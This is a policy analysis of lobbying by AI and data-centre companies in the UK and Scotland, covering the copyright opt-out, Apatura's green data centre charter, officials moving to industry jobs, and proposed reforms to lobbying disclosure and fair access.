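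On 13 October, Dinenage wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which department was now in charge after a reorganisation of government. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the government would launch a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and faces, which it had planned for the summer, and requested answers by 30 October. Meanwhile, the courts may change the position without ministers. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty Images was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November to find the AI company Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright, after failing in the High Court.

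The retreat suggests that money and access do not always get technology companies what they want. *Revealed*, an earlier investigation by Democracy for Sale, found that ministers and senior officials held 161 recorded meetings with five large American technology companies and two industry groups in the second half of 2024. The companies still did not get their exception. This is consistent with the work of Baumgartner and his colleagues, since two well-resourced sides fought each other and the law did not change.

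Leaving the law unchanged is also a smaller defeat for AI companies than it appears. In its report, the government expects most training to take place in countries with the most permissive rules. Unchanged British law is therefore less of a problem for a developer that trains in the United States than for a British songwriter, who still has no legal right to find out which songs a company has used.

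The case gives Transparency International UK some support, because ministers gave up a plan that favoured AI companies after hearing from a well-organised opposing side. But the creative industries had met ministers before December 2024 without stopping the plan. A public consultation, a fight in Parliament and a campaign by celebrities such as Elton John followed, and those probably mattered more than any extra meetings. People who live beside a proposed data centre could use the same channels if the government opened them, though they would lack the celebrity support.

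### Defining a "green" data centre

The Scottish Government has supported "green" data centres since 2021. Its 2023 planning framework made them "national developments", so a developer does not have to prove that Scotland needs one. The framework did not define "green", which left councils to decide whether a project qualified. A developer could therefore gain a great deal from a favourable definition.

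Apatura has proposed more data centres in Scotland than any other firm. Documents that Dobson obtained for The Ferret under freedom of information law give an unusually complete account of its lobbying in 2026.

A government official discussed Apatura's work on a definition at a networking event the company held in a Glasgow club on 30 April. On 5 May the official emailed to ask for what Apatura had developed so far. The company sent its "green data centre charter" the next day and asked for a short supportive quote. The charter called for data centres to use as much green energy as possible, save water, supply waste heat to nearby buildings and benefit local people.

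On 8 May another part of the government invited Apatura to speak at a London investment summit promoting Scotland as a place to build data centres. Later that month, Apatura asked again about the endorsement. Officials replied that they couldn't comment yet, because the government had not appointed ministers after the election and the definition was still an open policy question.

A working group of officials discussed the charter on 17 June. One thought it was "broadly consistent with our approach". Others objected that it contained no numerical standards, and would rather have endorsed something from a wider trade body than from a single firm. The government eventually decided not to endorse it, as Apatura confirmed to The Ferret.

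In August ministers tightened their control over planning and required an environmental impact assessment for two proposed data centres, including Apatura's at Wester Hermiston, near Edinburgh. Goodlad, the public finance minister, said that the voices of affected communities "must be central to any considerations".

Hall and Deardorff's theory fits the early part of this case well. Officials already wanted green data centres but had no definition of them, and a company offered a definition it had written. The documents show no favour in return for the draft and little sign that anyone changed their mind. Apatura described the correspondence as a normal part of making policy in a new field and denied seeking preferential treatment for its projects.

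Kat Jones, the director of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, complained that the government had not asked any environmental charity for a definition. According to DIGIT, Jones had pointed out that developers call their projects green because they use electricity from Scotland's grid, and that every household in Scotland is green by this standard. Her group could publish that argument, but officials circulated and marked up Apatura's draft.

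So access did not get Apatura its endorsement, and ministers then created difficulties for one of its projects. The company may still have shaped the definition in the forthcoming planning guidance. It will be weak evidence of this if the guidance includes renewable power, careful use of water and reuse of heat, because almost anyone would include those aims, and Data Centre Review's *Five years on, where is Scotland’s green data centre strategy?* (2026) lists the same three in Scotland's AI strategy. The evidence would be stronger if the guidance copied the charter's wording or, like the charter, set no numbers. Strict limits on energy and water use would suggest that the objections raised in June had prevailed.

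### Officials who join AI companies

Spotlight on Corruption's findings for July 2024 to June 2026 include 38 ministers and senior civil servants hired by AI companies. Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker (2026) report in *The Palantir pipeline* that Palantir alone has hired more than 30 senior UK officials, some from departments that had awarded it work. Palantir holds £670 million in government contracts. The two counts of hires may overlap and may use different periods and definitions of "senior", so adding them together would not give a reliable total.

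A former official can help a company because she knows how a department reaches decisions, which arguments its lawyers will accept and whom to call. American evidence suggests that contacts matter at least as much as expertise. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, even though their knowledge of policy had not changed.

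The influence could also begin before the official leaves, since someone who hopes to work for an AI company in two years may treat it leniently now, perhaps without noticing. Records of meetings could not reveal this, and a freedom of information request probably wouldn't either, because the company need not have asked for anything. Rules on jobs after government are meant to limit this danger, but Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reports that the Ethics and Integrity Commission has called for stronger ones.

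The total of 38 doesn't show how many of the recruits had made decisions about the company that hired them, or how many now lobby rather than manage staff or write software. There is also no comparison with banks, consultancies or universities, which hire former officials too. AI companies grew quickly in those two years and needed experienced people, and a civil servant who understands procurement is an obvious hire. A list of each person's old responsibilities, new job and date of moving would be much more informative.

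openDemocracy found that the Tony Blair Institute think tank and the Ellison Institute of Technology placed senior staff in the science department while it was developing AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then seconded them straight back to the same job. Another of the institute's staff wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to openDemocracy's story, reposted by Salisbury CND as *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*.

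Clifford, the plan's named author, had financial interests in almost 500 technology firms. Democracy for Sale reported that he had declared them to the department, which did not publish them. His investment firm also held stakes in at least eight companies involved in the Startup Coalition.

These arrangements bring an outside view closer to the decision than any meeting could, because a secondee can draft a policy directly instead of having to persuade the person drafting it. They also have an innocent explanation. Few career civil servants understood AI in 2024, and most of the people who did worked in or around the industry. The government had to accept some conflicts of interest to get expert advice quickly, but it could have made Clifford's interests public.

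### Whether commitment came before access

Ministers can reasonably reply that their critics have cause and effect reversed, because a government that has already decided to rely on AI for economic growth will naturally invite AI companies in. The science department made roughly this argument to Democracy for Sale, saying that it made "no apologies for regularly engaging with the sector" and would always act in the public interest.

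Several facts support the ministers. The government advertised for bids for the zones. A Scottish official asked Apatura for its charter before the company sent it. Before that, Scottish Enterprise's *Green Datacentres Programme Update* had described work to attract investors to Scottish ministers and recommended that they note the "continued partnership working" with industry. Nineteen days after Labour won the 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, met Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who agreed to act as a "sense check" on the government's AI plans. This suggests that Kyle's department already had some plans.

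But a committed minister can still be influenced. Kyle may have been certain that he wanted more AI but quite uncertain about how to regulate it, and a trusted adviser from Google could have affected his views on regulation. Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that the politician already agrees with the lobbyist. An enthusiastic minister who gets free help from AI companies may move faster and further than she could have alone, and give less time to everything else.

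The government was already committed to AI when it took office in July 2024, and conversations with companies while in opposition may have helped to convince it. In September 2024 Kyle and the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, held a video call with Amazon Web Services executives, in which Kyle stressed how much he had dealt with Amazon in opposition, including on a visit to its Seattle headquarters. The transparency returns cover only ministers, so they don't record whom Kyle met before he became one.

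On the same call, an executive asked about the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which was then looking into Amazon's investment in the AI company Anthropic. Kyle offered to speak up for Amazon and described himself as a champion of the industry, Democracy for Sale reported. The CMA dropped the case before the end of September, but the timing does not show that Kyle influenced the decision. The CMA is independent, and it said the deal did not meet the legal thresholds for a merger investigation. It also continued a separate inquiry into Amazon's cloud business. Kyle's offer was a poor way for a minister to talk about a regulator's live case, whether or not it made any difference.

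Documents could be better evidence than dates for choosing between the two explanations. If officials settled a policy's details before they met the companies and did not change them afterwards, the ministers' version is probably right. If a draft changed after a meeting in a way that the company had asked for and officials had not considered, the company probably influenced it. Correspondence would also show who requested the meeting, though a minister who invites a company in can still be swayed by it.

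The most useful decisions to examine are those where a pro-AI government and an AI company want different things. Both want data centres built, so a new zone is weak evidence that lobbying changed the decision. But a government that cares about growth should offer the smallest discount that will attract a developer, while the developer wants the largest it can get. The jobs estimates and planning rules offer similar tests. Another would be to compare developers that met ministers with equally promising ones that didn't.

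The Scottish discount would be a good first case to examine. Someone in government calculated the £24 figure, presumably from a model of how much the grid would save. If the working papers show the same figure before and after the meetings of autumn 2025, based on costs that officials had checked themselves, the government has a strong defence. If the figure began at, say, £15 and rose after a developer threatened to build in Norway, the public would have reason to ask whether anyone had tested the threat.

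## Proposals for reform and the objections to them

Transparency International UK asks for both disclosure, which lets the public see whom ministers have heard, and fair access, which means that ministers hear from more people. Either could happen without the other. If the government had published every meeting about AI Growth Zones the next day, the meetings would still have included just as few community groups.

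Standards bodies have long wanted ministers to disclose their meetings with lobbyists and to hear from a wider range of people. In the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Strengthening transparency around lobbying* (2021), Jane Martin asked how decision-makers could hear "a full range of views" without vested interests "cornering the market". Most detailed proposals since then have been about disclosure, perhaps because it is easier to make ministers publish their meetings than to change whom they meet.

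### The Ethics and Integrity Commission's plan

On 11 March 2026 Keir Starmer asked the commission to review the rules on lobbying, disclosure and access to government, according to the UK government's *Ethics and Integrity Commission to review lobbying, disclosure and access to government* (2026). He had already sacked Peter Mandelson as ambassador to the United States. Génération Sans Tabac's *The British government has been urged to take more effective action* (2026), an article from a French anti-smoking group, reports that Mandelson had kept a stake in a lobbying firm while in the post. AI did not prompt the review, and the commission's proposals apply to every industry.

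The commission reported on 9 July. Its chair, Doug Chalmers, told MPs that the current system fails the principle of openness, one of seven standards expected of everyone in British public office. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Ethics and Integrity Commission on the EIC's Report* (2026) also quotes him as saying that lobbying is a valuable part of democracy.

The main proposal is a single digital platform. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) explains that lobbyists would enter their clients, their organisation's funding, the subjects they lobby on, and their meetings and other communications with government. Departments would enter the date, purpose and attendees of each meeting. Readers could then compare two accounts of the same meeting, which they can't do at Westminster now. Chalmers, writing for the Ethics and Integrity Commission, adds that the platform would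 show the government who is lobbying its different departments.

All organisations that lobby would have to register, including those that lobby through their own staff. The commission would end the exemptions for businesses that are not registered for VAT and for those that lobby only incidentally. According to Civil Service World, it would also require lobbyists to register contacts with special advisers, directors general, directors, non-executive directors and outside advisers of similar rank, whether paid or unpaid. These outside advisers could include someone like Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Government would refuse to discuss lobbying matters with any organisation that had not registered.

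Departments would submit their returns monthly, and the government would publish them within two months. The returns would describe meetings more fully and cover special advisers' meetings, lobbyists' WhatsApp messages and informal meetings, such as those at party conferences. The commission also wants the government to consult on raising the maximum fine for lobbyists who break the rules, and suggests increasing it from £7,500 to £75,000.

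Registering in-house lobbyists and ending the two exemptions would require a new Act of Parliament. Ministers can already add special advisers to the consultant register by regulation, and they can improve the departments' returns without legislation. In a joint statement by Unlock Democracy and the other campaign groups, Spotlight on Corruption's director lists monthly publication and the disclosure of special advisers' meetings and informal communications among the changes that need no new law. The prime minister could make these changes without Parliament, and they would have covered Varun Chandra's meetings with technology companies and Palantir's messages to Zubir Ahmed.

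Campaigners want the government to go further. Spotlight on Corruption suggests that Parliament consider how to record lobbying of opposition leaders and frontbench spokespeople. Such a record might have covered Peter Kyle's dealings with Amazon before he became a minister. It also wants departments to publish secondments, such as the one that returned a senior civil servant from the Tony Blair Institute to the government's AI programme. The commission did not propose a compulsory code of conduct for lobbyists, but said it might later review whether one was needed.

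The commission was more cautious about the Business Appointment Rules, which cover the jobs that ministers and officials take after leaving government. It recommended a public list of people and employers who seriously breach the rules, and asked the Cabinet Office to explore sanctions. Witnesses told the commission that the rules could not be enforced without criminal penalties, and the commission worried that a harsher system would discourage talented people from joining the civil service.

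Transparency International UK proposes a two-year ban on people joining a company if they had significant, direct responsibility for policy, regulation or contracts relevant to it. It found that 177 of the 604 new jobs that former ministers and senior officials took between January 2017 and June 2022 overlapped with their old brief. The ban would probably affect more of the officials now joining AI companies than a list of rule-breakers would, because the current rules allow many of these moves.

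### One meeting before and after reform

Suppose an AI company's in-house head of policy meets the energy secretary's special adviser on 3 March. She asks for a larger electricity discount for data centres in Scotland, and that evening sends him the company's calculations over WhatsApp.

Under today's rules, neither contact appears in any public record, so a journalist would have no particular reason to ask for the messages.

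If the government changed only its own returns, the department would report the meeting and the message in its return for March, and the public could read about them by about the end of May. The entry might say that the company had discussed electricity prices for Scottish data centres. If the government had not yet settled the discount, an opponent could also ask for a meeting or send the adviser rival figures.

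If Parliament also changed the law, the company would have to register before the adviser agreed to see its head of policy. Its own entry would show what it was lobbying about and how it was funded. If the company wrote that it had asked for a larger discount and the department wrote "introductory meeting", any reader could notice the difference and ask about it.

The public still would not learn what the adviser replied, whether he believed the calculations, or whether officials had already planned a larger discount. But a researcher would know which department to ask and which week's documents to request.

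These reforms would also make Transparency International UK's count harder to compare from year to year. Advisers' meetings and lobbyists' messages would enter the records for the first time, so the total could double in a year even if nobody lobbied more. The charity would have to count ministers' formal meetings separately to compare later years with 2025.

### Earlier attempts at reform

Much of the commission's plan had been proposed before. Its predecessor, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, asked in 2013 for disclosure to cover special advisers. The Greensill scandal led to two more sets of proposals in 2021. The first came in August, in *Review into the Development and Use of Supply Chain Finance* (Boardman, 2021), which the government had commissioned from the lawyer Nigel Boardman. He wanted departments to publish their returns faster and describe meetings better.

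The second was the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Upholding Standards in Public Life*, which called transparency around lobbying "poor". The table lists the report's nine recommendations on lobbying and what had come of each by spring 2026. It is based mainly on the annex to Transparency International UK's evidence to the commission.

| Recommendation in 2021 | Position by spring 2026 |
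|---|---|
| One searchable database for all departments' returns | Gifts and hospitality collated, but not searchable; meetings still scattered |
| Stricter standards for describing meetings, with checks on compliance | New guidance in December 2023, but descriptions no better |
| Monthly publication | Gifts and hospitality only |
| Meetings of directors general and directors | Directors general and some directors |
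| Special advisers' meetings | Only those with senior media executives |
| Informal lobbying included in the returns | Not done |
| Guidance that informal lobbying, including by WhatsApp or Zoom, must be reported to officials | Formal video and phone meetings covered, but not WhatsApp |
| Consultants to register contacts with special advisers and senior officials | Not done |
| Consultants to declare the date, recipient and subject of their lobbying | Not done |

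On this evidence, the government had carried out five of the nine recommendations in part and none in full. Carrying out all nine would still have left in-house lobbyists off the register. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), a professional body whose members include lobbyists, gave only four of the nine a green rating for how well they would deliver transparency, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New CIPR paper calls on lobbying review to go further*.

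The Conservative government replied to the committee in 2023 in the Cabinet Office's *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government*. It accepted in principle that the consultant register should cover the same officials as the returns. But according to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Lobbying building a culture of openness and transparency* (2023), it would not commit to changing the law until it had seen how new returns affected departments. The government also refused to extend disclosure to "letters, WhatsApp messages, impromptu phone calls or emails", according to a City AM comment piece, *Bring WhatsApp out of the dark*.

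In May 2024 a committee of MPs reported that, according to witnesses, some meetings between ministers and companies were missing from the returns even though official government social media accounts had announced them (Wired-Gov). Wider rules would not fix this, because departments were already supposed to list those meetings. Parallel Parliament's *Lobbying* (2025) shows that in July 2025 the new Labour government declined to give the MPs a full response, partly because the committee had reported under the previous government.

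The Conservatives had also promised a central register of ministers' meetings. Transparency International UK told the commission in April 2026 that Labour had not yet funded it.

### The government's response since July 2026

In March 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said the government would publish the review's findings and respond to them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Integrity Commission and Lobbying* (2026). Starmer left office 11 days after the commission reported, and the decision passed to Andy Burnham. As of early December, the government does not appear to have published its response or introduced a bill. Campaigners had asked for a bill in the next King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws.

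The Ethics and Integrity Commission pressed the government for reform three times in October. On the 12th its chief executive, Stu Sterling, wrote in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On* that many of its predecessor's recommendations on lobbying "remain unacted upon". He urged the government to improve its own data immediately and start work on legislation. The next day, the commission's *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* called for faster reform, including of lobbying. On the 22nd Chalmers wrote that "momentum has slowed" and that the government risked losing the chance for major improvements, though he credited it with progress on local government and political finance.

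Five months is not unusually long to consider a new law, especially with a change of prime minister. The delay in improving the departments' returns is harder to justify, because ministers can do that without a bill.

### Reform in Scotland

The commission's plan would bring Westminster up to the Scottish standard on in-house lobbyists and special advisers, and take it beyond that standard on phone calls, messages and the frequency of reports.

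MSPs reviewed the 2016 Act during the parliamentary session that ended in 2021. The Scottish Parliament's *Post-legislative scrutiny* covers the exemption for unpaid lobbying, how often lobbyists should report, and practical matters such as the register's search function. According to Transparency International UK, the registrar planned to relaunch the register's website with improved functions on 8 May 2026. A better website makes entries easier to find, but the register would still omit contacts that lobbyists don't have to report.

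Treating all calls alike, whether or not the camera is on, would close the Zoom loophole with little extra work for lobbyists.

Extending the Act to written messages would be a bigger change. If it covered emails but no longer exempted unpaid lobbying, each of the 508 supporters of Action to Protect Rural Scotland who emailed their MSPs in September might have had to file a report. If it kept the exemption, only emails from the charity's paid staff would need reporting.

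### Canada's monthly reports

Transparency International UK recommends Canada's system as a model to build on. Canada has had a statutory register since 1989. It covers in-house and consultant lobbyists, who report their contacts with ministers, advisers and legislators every month.

According to Transparency International UK's comparison of registers, the system records written communications in a lobbyist's registration details. The public can therefore learn that a company writes to officials, but a single message like Palantir's would not necessarily get its own dated entry.

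Canada also requires companies to register their in-house lobbyists only if lobbying is a "significant part" of their duties. For more than a decade the regulator took this to mean 32 hours over four weeks, added up across a company's employees. In July 2025 it cut the threshold to eight hours. An AI company whose staff spent 12 hours lobbying in four weeks would have to register now, but would not have had to before the change.

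A representative of the Government Relations Institute of Canada (GRIC) told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the regulator, the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying, had made the change without clear public evidence of a problem. The Office wants to go further, and had earlier recommended abolishing the threshold and making registration the default. MPs are now reviewing the law, and in March 2026 the commissioner gave them 21 recommendations for improving it, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying (2026).

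Canada's experience shows that monthly reporting is workable. It also suggests that Britain should decide early who must register, because a high threshold can leave out companies that lobby briefly but effectively. Monthly reports let Canadians see sooner whom their ministers have met, but they don't oblige ministers to meet anyone else.

### The burden on small organisations

The UK government's first proposal for a register of lobbyists was deliberately narrow. *Introducing statutory register of lobbyists* said the government did not want to capture or deter ordinary contact between constituents and MPs, or communication between government and business leaders or community organisations. Reformers now want to record many of those conversations with business leaders, but the concern about community organisations is still reasonable.

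Ireland ran into the same difficulty. Its regulator wanted to close a loophole that left informal coalitions of business interests outside the lobbying law. The responsible department replied that it would be "very difficult" to do so without also catching smaller local groups (quoted in Standards in Public Office Commission, 2019).

The work of reporting depends mostly on which contacts count. The average Scottish entry is about the length of a short email, so a charity that meets ministers twice a year could write its entries in an afternoon. But Transparency International UK wants lobbyists to report every form of communication, with its date, subject and recipient. A small charity that emailed an official each week would have to report about 50 contacts a year. The commission proposes lower fees for smaller organisations, which would reduce their costs but not the time they spend reporting.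 Transparency International UK would consider exempting groups that do little to influence government.

The rule against meeting unregistered organisations could hurt the people the charity most wants ministers to hear. An AI company with a policy team could register once with little effort. A residents' group like the one in Chapelhall might not know that it had to register until a minister's office turned it away. To prevent this, the department could register first-time visitors itself, or the law could exempt volunteers, as Scotland's does. The minister's return would still list the meeting.

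Professional lobbyists have less reason to object. The CIPR called the commission's plan "comprehensive and positive", according to Mace's *New lobbying recommendations* (2026), and had campaigned for reform for years. Consultants also have a commercial reason to welcome it, because they already have to register and their in-house rivals don't. Their support suggests that professionals can manage the paperwork, but it is weak evidence of how volunteers would cope.

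### Candour and evasion

Companies may speak less freely if the public will know about the conversation. The proposed entries would show the subject and purpose of a meeting but not its minutes, so a developer could tell a minister what electricity price it needed without the figure becoming public. But the subject alone can be sensitive. Rivals could learn from an entry about grid connections in Lanarkshire where a developer hoped to build. The government could delay publication for longer in such cases if somebody outside the department approved the delay.

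The European Commission has stricter rules. Since December 2024, more than 1,400 of its officials have been allowed to meet only registered lobbyists and have had to publish minutes as well as a record of each meeting. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) found that by May 2026 the Commission had recorded more meetings in its current term than in the whole of the previous one. Much of that increase reflects the wider rules, so it doesn't show that lobbying grew, but it does suggest that publicity has not driven lobbyists away. They may, however, have become more guarded in what they say.

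Lobbyists can also adapt to avoid reporting. The Queensland Integrity Commissioner's *Annual Report 2016–17* attributed low recorded activity in the Australian state partly to lobbyists who had become consultants and now had little direct contact with government. Under the British plan, a company that followed such a consultant's advice would still have to report its own contacts, but the public might not see who had advised it. The plan would also base the duty to register on what an organisation does, not on its legal form, which should make it harder to avoid registering by lobbying through an informal coalition like those in Ireland.

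Private messages are the hardest to monitor. If a lobbyist messages a minister's personal phone, officials won't know unless the minister tells them. Transparency International UK proposes banning the use of personal phones for government business. If a ban proves impractical, it suggests starting from the Martins Review, which the Scottish Government commissioned on its own use of messaging apps. Requiring both lobbyists and ministers to report messages would also help, because a message would stay hidden only if both left it out.

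A £75,000 fine would do little to deter a large AI company. On the government's estimate, the Scottish electricity discount could save a 500 MW data centre that much in about eight hours. Losing access to ministers would be a much stronger penalty, but only if ministers were prepared to turn away a company whose investment they wanted.

### Measures for fair access

Disclosure may leave access as unequal as before. Transparency International EU found that just 500 organisations account for 47 per cent of the European Commission's meetings in its current term, despite the EU's strict rules. The rules still serve their purpose of showing who gets meetings, and nobody could have calculated the figure without them. But getting ministers to hear from more people will require other measures as well.

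Spotlight on Corruption suggests that the government seek out under-represented groups, hold citizens' assemblies and run more inclusive consultations.

To put the first of these into practice, a department could publish an engagement plan whenever it starts work on a major policy, listing whom ministers intend to hear from and by what date. For AI Growth Zones, the department might have promised to meet unions, water experts and residents near likely sites before applications opened on 30 April 2025. Readers could then have checked those promises against the department's returns, which is one reason fair access depends on disclosure. A minister could still treat the meetings as a formality, so the department should also publish its answers to the main objections.

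A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, usually chosen by lottery, to hear evidence and make recommendations. It would suit the national questions that planning committees can't decide, such as how many data centres Britain should have. Its members wouldn't represent companies or need to win a minister's favour. But lobbyists would probably try to influence which experts the assembly heard, and ministers could ignore its advice. An assembly would also take time, whereas the government invited formal applications for AI Growth Zones less than four months after publishing the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

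Consultations have the best record in AI policy so far, because the one on copyright, according to the government, helped end the opt-out plan. But the creative industries were organised enough to send thousands of responses, while people near a proposed data centre would need more help to take part, such as local meetings and a plain account of the costs and benefits from someone other than the developer. A national consultation on data centres would not require a new law, but with five zones already chosen, it would come too late to influence where the first ones go.
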